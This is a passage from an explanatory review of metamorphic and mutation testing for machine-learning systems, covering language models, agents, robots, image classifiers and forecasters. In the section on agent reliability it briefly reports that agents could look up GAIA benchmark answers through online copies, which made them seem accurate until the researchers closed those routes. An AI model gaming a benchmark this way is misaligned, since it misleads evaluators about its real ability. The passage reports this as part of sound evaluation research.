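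The relations with rates of almost 0% are very easy to satisfy. In one of them, if sentence A implies B and B implies C, the model must not label the pair A and C "contradiction", so either "entailment" or "neutral" is acceptable.

The relation with an 80% violation rate swaps the names in pairs such as a mother and her child. If the model calls Ann the mother of Ben, it should call Ben the child of Ann after the swap. Cho and colleagues suspect that many violations in relation extraction arise because several answers are acceptable. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". But they list the swapping relation among those with few false alarms, so the models probably have trouble telling which way a relationship runs.

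### Comparison with labelled data

The datasets came with correct answers, which allowed the researchers to compare metamorphic testing with ordinary testing. They sorted every test by whether the model satisfied the relation and whether its answer to the source input matched the label. This gives the four outcome columns in their results, shown here as a grid with approximate shares of all tests:

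| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% (column 1) | 27% (column 2) |
| Relation violated | 11% (column 3) | 10% (column 4) |

In column 1, neither method finds a problem. Column 2 contains the wrong source answers that metamorphic testing misses, usually because the model makes a similar mistake on the follow-up input. In column 4, both methods report a problem. Metamorphic testing flagged 10 in 37 of all wrong source answers, or about 27%. For question answering alone, it flagged about one in eight.

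Column 3 is the most interesting to Cho and colleagues because only metamorphic testing reports a problem there. If the violation is genuine, the model answered the source input correctly but got the follow-up input wrong. However, the labels covered only the source inputs. When a relation requires an equivalent answer, a tester could reuse those labels for the follow-up inputs and catch these mistakes too. The advantage of metamorphic testing is therefore clearest when there are no labels.

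The labels were also unreliable for judging answers in relation extraction. Under them, 87% of the source answers counted as wrong, probably more because each label allows only one answer than because the models made mistakes.

### How many violations were genuine

The researchers then checked a sample by hand. They drew three violations at random for each combination of model, task and relation and divided them among themselves. They give the sample size as 967 in their results but as 937 in the introduction and in the *LLMORPH* paper. With 108 combinations of task and relation for each of three models, the sample could contain at most 972 violations, so 967 fits the design slightly better. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

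They judged 62% of the sampled violations genuine and the rest false alarms. This figure only approximates the share of genuine violations among all those found, because a relation with thousands of violations contributed no more to the sample than one with a handful. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across combinations of relation and task.

Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a person might not understand either. Whether a synonym changes the correct output also depends on the task. Changing "tallest building" to "highest building" in a question doesn't change the answer, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score.

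Faulty comparisons caused many of the other false alarms. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the similarity measure failed to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same thing. In relation extraction, a model might give two correct answers, describing Charles II as the son of Charles I in one run and as his successor in the next. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing for language software reported false alarm rates from 0% to 57%, so the problem is not limited to large language models.

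To measure random variation, Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating tests nine times with the same inputs. Of these, 28% broke the relation in all ten runs and 62% in at least six. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern. That seems a little generous, since more than a third of the tests broke it in half the runs or fewer. They also reran only the tests that had failed the first time, so they could not count tests that had passed by luck.

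Repeating a test doesn't separate genuine violations from false alarms. In the sample checked by hand, 21% of the genuine violations recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms. Among false alarms caused by a faulty transformation, 46% recurred every time, since a badly garbled question stays garbled in every run.

Tests that raise false alarms can still be useful if a team reruns them after every change to the model or its instructions. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations suited to the product and watching for changes in the violation rate. If false alarms make up a fairly steady share of the violations, a sudden rise in the rate still indicates that something has changed.

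### Paraphrases that a theorem prover can check

Some of these difficulties disappear when the text describes a logic problem. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) starts with a list of premises and a conclusion, each written both in English and as a logical formula. The model under test must classify the conclusion as true, false or unknown. The tool rewrites the formulas using 20 relations, for example by reordering the premises, renaming the symbols or negating the conclusion twice. The theorem prover Z3 checks that the rewriting rules preserve the meaning. A language model then translates only the changed formulas back into English, and the tool checks whether the answers to the original and rewritten problems match exactly.

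The study tested six models on 3,091 pairs of problems. The newest model with a known release date, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. Violation rates ranged from 20.84% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.44% for DeepSeek Reasoner.

Because these problems have known answers, the results also show how often a model gives the same wrong answer twice. Zhou and colleagues define this share but do not list it in their summary of results. It follows from the figures they do list, since the two answers must be both correct, different from each other, or wrong in the same way:

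| Model | Both correct | Different answers | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest violation rate and o4-mini the second-lowest, but DeepSeek Reasoner solved both versions slightly more often. Ranking the models by violation rate alone would have put o4-mini well ahead.

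The translation back into English remains a weak point. In one example, the conclusion "A large complex is southeast of Baku" became a sentence containing the words "there exists at least one x, such that both x is LargeComplex". A model may misinterpret such prose even if its reasoning is sound. This may help explain why rewriting the conclusion and renaming symbols had violation rates of about 33%, compared with 16% for rearranging the premises.

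### Agents and the final state of the world

Many products wrap a language model in other software, and a tester can apply metamorphic relations to the whole product. *Not as Sweet by Another Name: Format Robustness in LLM Document Workflows* (2026) concerns one such relation, that changing a document's file format should not substantially change the output.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a calendar or a booking system, and takes several steps to complete a task. A metamorphic test of an agent should compare the results of its actions. Suppose one user asks an agent to "book a meeting with Ana tomorrow at 3 pm" and another writes "I need to see Ana tomorrow, 3 pm". The agent might check the calendar before booking in one run and book straight away in the other. Both runs should put the same meeting in the calendar, but their steps and closing messages can differ.

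Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, calls this an action metamorphic relation. A task starts in a state S₀, such as an empty calendar, and the agent's actions lead to a final state S_f. A verifier v returns 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not. If S′_f is the final state after the tester rewords the task, the usual relation is

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀).

This version does not avoid the oracle problem, because someone must write a verifier for each task. It also holds if the agent fails both times. A tester without a verifier could compare the two calendars directly, ignoring details such as booking numbers that differ in every run.

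Gupta tried the idea on 20 small tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two older models. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% after rewording, which included adding irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Each figure comes from 160 runs, so the difference is 14 runs. Half of all runs also included simulated faults in the tools.

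### Prompt robustness in newer agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They measure sensitivity to wording as

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy on the original tasks and Acc_para is its accuracy on paraphrased ones. A score of 1 means that paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page gives that model an accuracy of 42.3% on one set of tasks and a prompt score of 0.737, which implies an accuracy of about 31% after paraphrasing.

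Computing the ratio requires known answers, and the ratio can miss changes that a violation rate counts. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, its accuracy stays the same and the ratio is a perfect 1, but a metamorphic test would report 20 violations.

The researchers used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative and changes records in a database. It succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files or calculations, each with a short correct answer.

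GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. Such paraphrases don't always preserve a task's difficulty. In one GAIA-style example, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one rewritten version, the user mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Making tasks easier in this way would make agents look more robust than they are.

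Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misunderstandings compound less on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions make sense there. On the open web, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

The team also renamed data fields and changed date formats in the tools' replies, and made some of the tools fail. Most models handled both well. Their sensitivity to wording varied more. In a late November 2026 copy of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers the same 15 models, prompt robustness scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scores 0.90, while the agent with the best prompt score has an accuracy of only 50.3%. The newest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus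 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues see modest improvements in prompt robustness among the latest models.

Before publishing the final scores, the team discovered that agents could reach the GAIA answers, for instance through online copies of the benchmark. They closed the routes they found. An agent that looks up the answers can seem accurate and robust to rewording of the questions.

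### Robots that follow spoken-style commands

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a command such as "pick the apple", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually test it in simulation with a goal check, which looks at whether the robot ends up holding the apple. Such a check has to be written for every task, and it ignores how the robot moved. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compare the robot's paths instead. They use five relations:

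- If the tester replaces the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick", the path should stay about the same.
- If the tester adds an irrelevant object 10 cm from the target, the path should stay about the same.
- If the tester slightly changes the lighting, the path should stay about the same.
- If the tester negates the command ("Don't pick the apple"), the path should change.
- If the tester moves the target, the path should change by a roughly proportional amount.

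They measure the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each free to slow down or stop but not to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For the first three relations, this distance must stay below a threshold δ. For negation, it must exceed δ. If the tester moves the target by a distance ‖Δp‖, the relation is

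α‖Δp‖ ≤ d_F ≤ β‖Δp‖,

where d_F is the Fréchet distance and α and β set how much the path may under- or overreact.

The study covered five models, two simulated robot arms and four tasks, such as putting one object inside another. Valle and colleagues began with 1,864 runs that had passed the goal check and applied all five relations to each, which gave 9,320 pairs. They also ran the goal check on every follow-up run. The results depend on the threshold:

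| Threshold | Violation only | Failed goal check only | Both | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 | 25% |

The overall violation rates are little use for judging the robots, because the researchers set the thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances they had already observed. About half of the pairs will exceed a threshold set at the median, however good the robot is. Running the same command twice in an unchanged scene would have given a more meaningful threshold, because it would show how much the paths vary on their own.

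Violations and failed tasks are weakly associated. At 0.2 metres, 2,519 pairs both broke a relation and failed the goal check, compared with about 2,080 expected by chance if the two were unrelated.

Violation rates also varied by relation. At the loosest threshold, adding an irrelevant object caused the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Negation caused the highest rate in most of the others, which suggests that some robots start a task, such as picking up an apple, when told not to. Synonyms and lighting caused fewer violations.

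Two robotics experts watched paired videos of 192 failures, half flagged by the goal check and half by the metamorphic tests, to see what kinds of mistakes the robots made. In most runs that failed only the goal check, the robot left the task unfinished or did actions in the wrong order. The metamorphic violations included many roundabout paths, jerky corrections and collisions. In some of these runs the robot still put the object in the right place, so the goal check counted them as successes.

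## What a violation proves, and what a pass leaves open

The classifier that labelled a photograph "white shark" and its mirror image "washbasin" was wrong at least once. Across a set of tests, the same reasoning turns a violation rate into a minimum error rate. But a network can pass every test and still make many mistakes.

### From violations to errors

Take a relation that requires the same label for a source input x and a follow-up input x′. Suppose the relation is valid, so that c(x) = c(x′), and each input has exactly one correct label. If the network gets both inputs right, its two outputs are equal. Whenever they differ, it got at least one of them wrong. Over all the pairs in a test, this gives

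v ≤ e₁ + e₂,

where v is the violation rate, e₁ is the error rate on the source inputs and e₂ is the error rate on the follow-up inputs. The average of the two error rates is therefore at least v/2.

The language model trial by Cho and colleagues had an average violation rate of 18%, and the researchers judged 62% of the violations they checked to be genuine. Multiplying the two suggests that about 11% of pairs contained a real mistake. Since a violation can occur when only one of the pair's two outputs is wrong, the average error rate was at least half that, or 5.6%. This figure is rough because the 62% is approximate.

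The bound doesn't show how the mistakes divide between source and follow-up inputs. They could all be on follow-up inputs that no user would ever send.

Random variation does not weaken the bound. If a model answers "Paris" to a question and "Lyon" when asked again, at least one of the answers is wrong, whatever caused the change. The randomness matters only when a tester wants to attribute the change to the paraphrase.

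Several follow-up inputs per source can give a stronger bound. Suppose a model answers ten paraphrases of one question with "Paris" six times and "Lyon" four times. At most six answers are right, so at least 40% are wrong.

The argument also applies to relations that require something other than equal outputs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a model that forecasts a football World Cup. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made at least one bad forecast, though nobody can tell which one before the tournament.

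Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do, so no person can reliably check its ratings of positions. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings of rotated and mirrored copies. The largest difference between copies of a position exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of positions, 0.25 for 0.6% and 0.5 for 0.09%. When the ratings of two equivalent copies differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more.

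Another test checked whether Leela's rating of a position stayed similar after the move it recommended. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black made the recommended move, which gave White a chance to checkmate.

A genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many such blunders as random sampling did. This helps developers who want examples to fix, but the search's violation rate is a minimum error rate only for the positions it selected.

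A similar bound holds for predicted probabilities. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) examines networks that predict entries in tables. Such a network can estimate the joint distribution of two entries by predicting either one first and then the other given the first. The estimates from the two orders should agree. If the total variation distance between them (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event) is Δ, at least one estimate is Δ/2 or more from the true distribution.

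### Errors that never cause a violation

A low violation rate puts no upper limit on the error rate. A classifier that labels every pet photograph "dog" never violates a same-output relation, but if 95% of the photographs show cats, it is wrong about all of those.

If a classifier tells cats from dogs with 97% accuracy, swapping its two output labels reduces its accuracy to 3%. The swap doesn't change which pairs of inputs get the same label, so both versions have exactly the same violations, and no number of same-output tests can tell them apart.

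*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proves a related result for two models that judge pairs of contradictory claims. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and a tester can see this without knowing which claim is true. If both accept only the false claim, their verdicts look the same as correct ones. Counting errors of the first kind therefore gives a minimum for shared error without any labels. A tester cannot work out the rate of the second kind from unlabelled verdicts, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would turn right answers into wrong ones without changing what the tester sees.

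For a same-output relation, the average error rate has three parts:

(e₁ + e₂)/2 = v/2 + b/2 + s.

Here b is the share of pairs with two different wrong answers, and s is the share with the same wrong answer twice. The violation rate v includes b but not s.

The logic problems that Zhou and colleagues used show how large s can be. Violations alone give minimum error rates of 10.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Adding the pairs on which each model gave the same wrong answer twice raises both minimums to 28.6%.

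The bound gives a minimum of only 6% for Cho and colleagues' question-answering tests, but about 24% of the source answers were wrong according to the dataset's labels.

This problem may get worse as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a language model repeats when it answers the same question several times. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their repeated errors stayed about as frequent or became more so. The study resampled answers to unchanged questions, so paraphrasing might still expose some of the repeated errors. If the pattern also holds for paraphrases, violation rates will fall faster than error rates as models grow. Different models often repeat different errors, so a second model can help detect them.

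A tester can also estimate s by having people label a random sample of the pairs that passed. If the model gave the same wrong answer to both inputs in 12 of 400 sampled pairs, then about 3% of passes contain an error that the test missed.

### When the change alters the correct answer

The bound assumes that the relation is valid for every pair. If the change alters the correct label in a share q of the pairs, some violations will occur even when both outputs are right, and the bound weakens to

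(e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ (v − q)/2.

Even a small q can produce mostly false alarms when a network is accurate. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images that the network labels correctly, and the alteration accidentally changes the correct label of 20 of them. If the network labels 99% of the altered images correctly, it will change its label for about 30 images, correctly for about 20 and wrongly for about 10. The test counts all 30 as violations, so about two-thirds of the violations are false alarms. If the network labeled 99.9% of the altered images correctly, there would be about 20 false alarms for each genuine error.

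In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often this happens. They studied five tools that alter or generate images until a classifier gives a label different from the expected one. The tools started from images of handwritten fives in MNIST, fives on house numbers in SVHN, and pizzas in ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 images for each digit dataset, and all but DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet, produced 20 for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella then paid 220 crowd workers to say what the images showed, and two workers judged each image.

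In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images that people could recognise as belonging to the dataset. The second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their original label. Both percentages exclude images on which the two people disagreed.

| Tool | Method | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes lighting, adds patches | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
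| DLFuzz | Adds slight noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Alters a generative network's input | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters a generative network's early layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit's outline | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad's results were especially misleading. The two judges agreed on 74 of its house-number images and recognised 67 of them as digits, but only about six were still fives. In most of the other cases, Sinvad had turned the five into another digit and then counted the classifier's new label as a mistake.

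These percentages cover only images that the classifier appeared to misclassify. Such images include a disproportionate share of those whose correct label has changed, as the arithmetic above shows. The percentages therefore show how far to trust the mistakes these tools report, but they exaggerate how often an alteration changes the label. Riccio and Tonella also cite one of their earlier studies, in which better classifiers' apparent mistakes were more likely to come from invalid images.

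Software can filter out some bad images. Riccio and Tonella tried two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a network to compress and rebuild the training images, then rejects any image the network rebuilds poorly. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human judges 78% of the time.

Despite that average, the validators failed seriously in some cases. The human judges accepted 75 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits and rejected 18. SelfOracle rejected 60 of those 75 and accepted all 18 that the judges had rejected. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a little grey was enough to make a readable digit look unfamiliar. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some in which people saw no real object. Neither validator checks the label either, so a 5 that has been changed into a convincing 1 will pass.

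### Separating real faults from bad relations

The surest way to make every violation a real error is to use only relations that hold exactly, as Fluri and colleagues mostly did. The tester then finds fewer errors, because many faults don't violate any exact relation.

Testers can also limit how much an altered image may differ from the original. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total change, not just each step. This keeps the tests close to images the team already has, so much of the input space goes unexplored. A limit also doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its label. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, but half of its valid house-number images no longer matched their original labels.

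Checking violations by hand is reliable but expensive. Cho and colleagues suggest ranking violations by the type of relation and by how much the two answers differ, so reviewers see the most likely errors first. A team could then label only those inputs.

Another approach is to work out where a relation applies. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) ran a small calculator program on 100 random pairs of digits and recorded which relations it broke. A rule-mining algorithm then searched the log for links between the inputs and the violations. One relation required the output to stay the same after the tester added a constant to both numbers. The addition function broke it every time because the relation holds only for subtraction. Another required the sum to increase after the tester multiplied both numbers by a constant greater than 1. It held in 99% of cases and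 failed when both numbers were 0.

The log shows which inputs produce violations, but a person has to work out why. If a road classifier violates a fog relation mostly on night-time images, the relation may be unsuitable for night scenes, or the classifier may be bad at them.

*Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) describes a more automatic method called MetaTrimmer. If someone has marked a relation as always applicable but the program violates it in some runs, the method assumes the mark was wrong. This makes sense only if the program is correct. On a faulty network, the method would discard or narrow the relations that had revealed the fault.

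*GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) has a similar limitation. The tool generates new relations for Java functions by searching for ones that the current program never breaks but faulty copies do. For 18 of 23 functions, it found relations that detected more than 20% of the planted faults. The tool treats the current program's behaviour as correct, so a person may need to check that the relations describe what the program should do. That assumption helps catch unwanted changes in later versions, but a newly trained network has no trusted earlier version.

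### Planting faults to test the relations

Somebody can inspect a false alarm, but a missed fault looks like a pass. To count missed faults, researchers plant known faults in a program and see how many the relations detect. They create these faults with mutation operators, but here they use them to measure the quality of the relations rather than of a labelled test set.

*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) did this for software that predicts computer outages. The software forecasts measurements such as memory use and gives a warning if a forecast crosses a threshold. One part selects useful measurements by calculating correlations, and another trains a neural network to make the forecasts.

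Several of their relations follow from how the program prepares its data. It rescales each value x to

(x − min) / (max − min),

using the smallest and largest values in the training data. If a tester adds 309 to every value, the 309 cancels out on both the top and the bottom. The network therefore trains on the same numbers as before, and its final forecast should simply rise by 309.

A related test adds a large constant only to the validation data, the separate data used to check the network. The shifted values lie far outside the training range, so the forecast should change by some amount other than the constant. If it rises by exactly the constant, the program is probably rescaling the validation data with that data's own minimum and maximum instead of the training data's. Ordinary validation can easily miss this mistake.

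The 19 relations uncovered eight previously unknown issues in software that was already in use and had been through the usual validation. Four were in the correlation module, which contains no neural network. The other four involved the order of the data, the amount of history the network used and its sensitivity to tiny input changes. Some of these concern design choices more than coding mistakes.

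The researchers had no access to the product's code, so they planted faults in a similar program that forecasts sales. They used a mutation tool to make 403 altered copies, then removed those that crashed or differed only in printed messages or training settings, which left 44. The relations caught 29 of these (66%), including 18 of 30 faults in the training code and 11 of 14 in the validation code. Three of the nine relations for the forecasting network made all the detections.

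The 66% depends on which faults the tool planted and which ones the researchers removed. It is also uncertain for another reason, because the program's forecasts vary between training runs even without a fault. Ten runs of the unaltered program gave these forecasts for the same input:

76.5, 78.0, 78.7, 83.2, 81.1, 74.5, 79.4, 76.0, 33.3, 64.5.

Dwarakanath and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean, from 63.4 to 81.6, and propose reporting a fault if retraining under a relation gives a result outside it. But two of the ten original runs, at 33.3 and 83.2, are also outside it, because the interval measures uncertainty about the mean and single runs can vary much more. Collecting more runs would narrow the interval and leave even more fault-free runs outside it. An interval wide enough for single runs would extend from about 44 to 101 and miss many faults.

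### Comparing groups of trained networks

Testers can avoid this problem by removing the randomness. In the earlier image-classifier trial that found 71% of the planted bugs, the researchers fixed the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They also had to run everything on ordinary processors, because the graphics processors that usually train networks introduce more randomness. Some standard functions have no repeatable version, and requiring repeatability can slow training.

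Fixing the seed doesn't always make the comparison fair, either. Suppose a relation reorders the columns of a table. With the same seed, the first column gets the same starting weights as before but now contains different data, so correct code can still produce a different network.

Rehman and Izurieta (2021), in *Statistical Metamorphic Testing of Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, leave the randomness in and compare groups of networks, a method they call statistical metamorphic testing. They train many networks on the original data and many on the transformed data, then check whether the two groups' predictions differ noticeably.

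*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2025) applies the method to two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its seven relations include blurring the images, turning them upside down and adding scattered dots. The relations transform the training images as well as the test images. Code that can learn from upright X-rays should learn about equally well from upside-down ones. The relations therefore test the training program, and a violation doesn't mean that a finished network lacks robustness.

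For each relation, 30 networks were trained on the original images and 30 on the transformed ones. The simplest comparison checks whether the most common label is the same in both groups. Suppose 25 of the 30 networks trained on original images label an X-ray "pneumonia", but only 16 of the 30 trained on transformed images do. The most common label is still the same, so this comparison finds no difference. A chi-square test compares all the counts. If the two groups behave alike, it gives a probability of about 1% for a difference at least this large.

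Comparing the networks' probabilities can reveal still smaller changes. In one of the researchers' examples, six original networks give a label an average probability of 0.74, while six trained on transformed data give it 0.53. All twelve networks choose that label over the only alternative, but the second group is far less certain. A t-test or a permutation test can check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the networks between the two groups and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the original one.

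The researchers made 103 mutants of the two programs and kept 14 after removing those that were invalid, crashed or behaved like the original. The relations caught 12 of the 14. How many mutants an individual relation caught depended heavily on which outputs the researchers compared. For the first program, rotating the images by 180 degrees caught none of the seven mutants when they compared majority labels, but five when they compared probabilities.

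Statistical tests also raise false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 31 of the 624 test X-rays would show a significant difference by chance even if the code were correct. A tester has to decide how many such differences count as a violation, and should run the same comparison on a program believed to be correct. Rehman and Izurieta checked beforehand that the transformations did not significantly reduce the original model's overall performance. This check is weaker because accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change.

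A looser threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. In their 2021 study, Rehman and Izurieta planted three faults in each of three programs. They reported results at both the 5% and 10% levels because a missed fault can do more harm than a false alarm in security or medicine. Training more networks reduces missed faults without loosening the threshold, but it takes more computation. Even if a tester reuses the 30 original networks for all seven X-ray relations, each version of the program needs 240 training runs, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

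The relations missed one of the nine faults in the 2021 study and two of the 14 in the 2025 study. All three were ordinary-looking coding mistakes that produced constant classifiers: each network gave every test input the same label, whether it had trained on original or transformed data. Testers can catch these faults without knowing the correct labels by counting how many different labels a network outputs across the test set. Checking accuracy against the correct labels would probably expose them too. On the X-ray test set, a network that always answers "pneumonia" has an accuracy of 62.5%, and one that always answers "normal" has 37.5%.

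## Mutation operators for deep networks and what they cost

Most of the mutants that ordinary mutation tools make from training programs are unusable. In the chest X-ray study, only 14 of the 103 mutants were usable. Ma and colleagues explain that even a slight edit can crash a training program, or make accuracy so low early in training that anybody would notice. They therefore designed mutation operators for deep learning. Their pre-training operators damage the training data or program, and their post-training operators damage the finished network.

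### Faults planted before training

DeepMutation, the tool built by Ma and colleagues, has eight pre-training operators. Five change the training data by duplicating, mislabelling, deleting or reordering examples, or by adding noise. A tester can apply these five to the whole training set or to one category, for instance by mislabelling only the sevens in a set of handwritten digits. The other three change the program by adding a layer, removing a layer, or removing a layer's activation function, the rule that turns each neuron's weighted sum into its output.

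Ma and colleagues say their operators are meant to measure test sets, not to simulate human mistakes, although mistakes like the ones the operators introduce do happen. Data from several sources often contain duplicates, and a developer can accidentally delete the line of code that defines a layer.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella wanted more realistic faults, so they drew the operators of their 2021 tool, DeepCrime, from three studies of mistakes that developers had really made. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, list the 24 operators that it offers. Five damage the training data, by changing labels, removing examples, adding noise, unbalancing the categories or making them overlap. The other 19 alter the training program. Many of these change a choice that developers make before training starts:

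- the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights
- the number of epochs, or full passes through the training data
- the batch size, which is the number of examples the program processes before each adjustment
- the loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce

Suppose a program trains a digit classifier for 12 epochs. To make a mutant, DeepCrime changes the 12 to, say, 3 and runs the altered program 20 times. It treats the 20 resulting networks as a single mutant. It also runs the original program 20 times for comparison.

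### Changes to a trained network

MuNN, an early post-training tool from 2018, has five operators. According to *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), they modify a network's neurons, activation functions, weights and biases (constants that neurons add to their sums). DeepMutation, also from 2018, has eight post-training operators as well as pre-training ones.

Its successor, DeepMutation++, dropped the pre-training operators. It has eight operators for feed-forward networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. Five change weights or neurons, and the other three remove, add or duplicate a layer. DeepMutation++ also has nine operators for recurrent networks, which process a sequence, such as a sentence, one piece at a time and carry information from each step to the next.

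The table shows some typical operators of both kinds.

| Stage | Operator | What it does | What the tester sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Wrong labels | Relabels some training examples | Share of examples |
| Pre-training | Missing data | Deletes some training examples | Share of examples |
| Pre-training | Lower learning rate | Makes each adjustment smaller | New rate |
| Pre-training | Different loss function | Changes what training tries to reduce | Which function |
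| Post-training | Weight noise | Changes weights by random amounts | Share of weights, amount of noise |
| Post-training | Weight shuffling | Rearranges the weights of a neuron's incoming connections | Share of neurons |
| Post-training | Neuron blocking | Cuts a neuron off from the next layer | Share of neurons |
| Post-training | Neuron inversion | Flips the sign of a neuron's sum before activation | Share of neurons |
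| Post-training | Layer removal | Takes out a whole layer | Nothing (the tool picks a layer at random) |

Layer removal works only on layers whose input and output have the same shape. Removing any other layer would give the next one an input of the wrong shape, and the network would not run.

### One operator on a tiny network

Imagine a network that sorts pet photographs using two measurements: a, for how pointed the ears are, and b, for the length of the snout. It has two hidden neurons:

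h₁ = max(0, 2a − b) and h₂ = max(0, 2b − a).

The activation function here replaces any negative sum with 0. The cat score is 1 × h₁, the dog score is 1 × h₂, and the network chooses the label with the higher score. It labels these three photographs correctly:

| Photograph | a | b | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 11 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Borderline cat | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Clear dog | 7 | 11 | 3 | 15 |

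Applying neuron blocking to the first hidden neuron changes its outgoing weight from 1 to 0. The cat score becomes 0 for every photograph, so the network labels both cats "dog". Either cat photograph kills this mutant, but a test set of only dog photographs would not.

Neuron inversion would change the first neuron to max(0, b − 2a), which is also 0 for all three photographs. The two mutants therefore give the same output on each photograph, so testing both is redundant.

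Weight noise can have a smaller effect. If it changes the 2 in the first neuron to 1.8, the borderline cat's score drops from 10 to 8.2, which is still above the dog score of 7. All three labels stay the same and the mutant survives. If the noise changes the 2 to 1.6, the cat score drops to 6.4 and the network labels the borderline cat a dog. It still labels the clear cat correctly, with a score of 10.6. Only a test set that includes the borderline photograph kills this mutant, so the mutant is a better check on the test set than the blocked neuron.

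### Strength settings

A mutant is trivial if almost any test set kills it, and equivalent if no test set can. Neither kind helps separate good test sets from bad ones. Most operators have a setting for the amount of damage, such as the share of weights to change, and a bad choice can produce either kind.

Altering the same percentage of the training data or of the trained network can have very different effects. Ma and colleagues altered 1% of the training data with their pre-training data operators and 1% of the weights or neurons with most of their post-training operators. On a small digit classifier, the pre-training mutants mislabelled an average of 0.23% of a sample of test images that the original had labelled correctly, and the post-training mutants mislabelled 4.38%. On a classifier of everyday objects, the pre-training mutants mislabelled more, at 17.20% compared with 11.48%. These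 averages also include the operators that change layers, which have no percentage setting.

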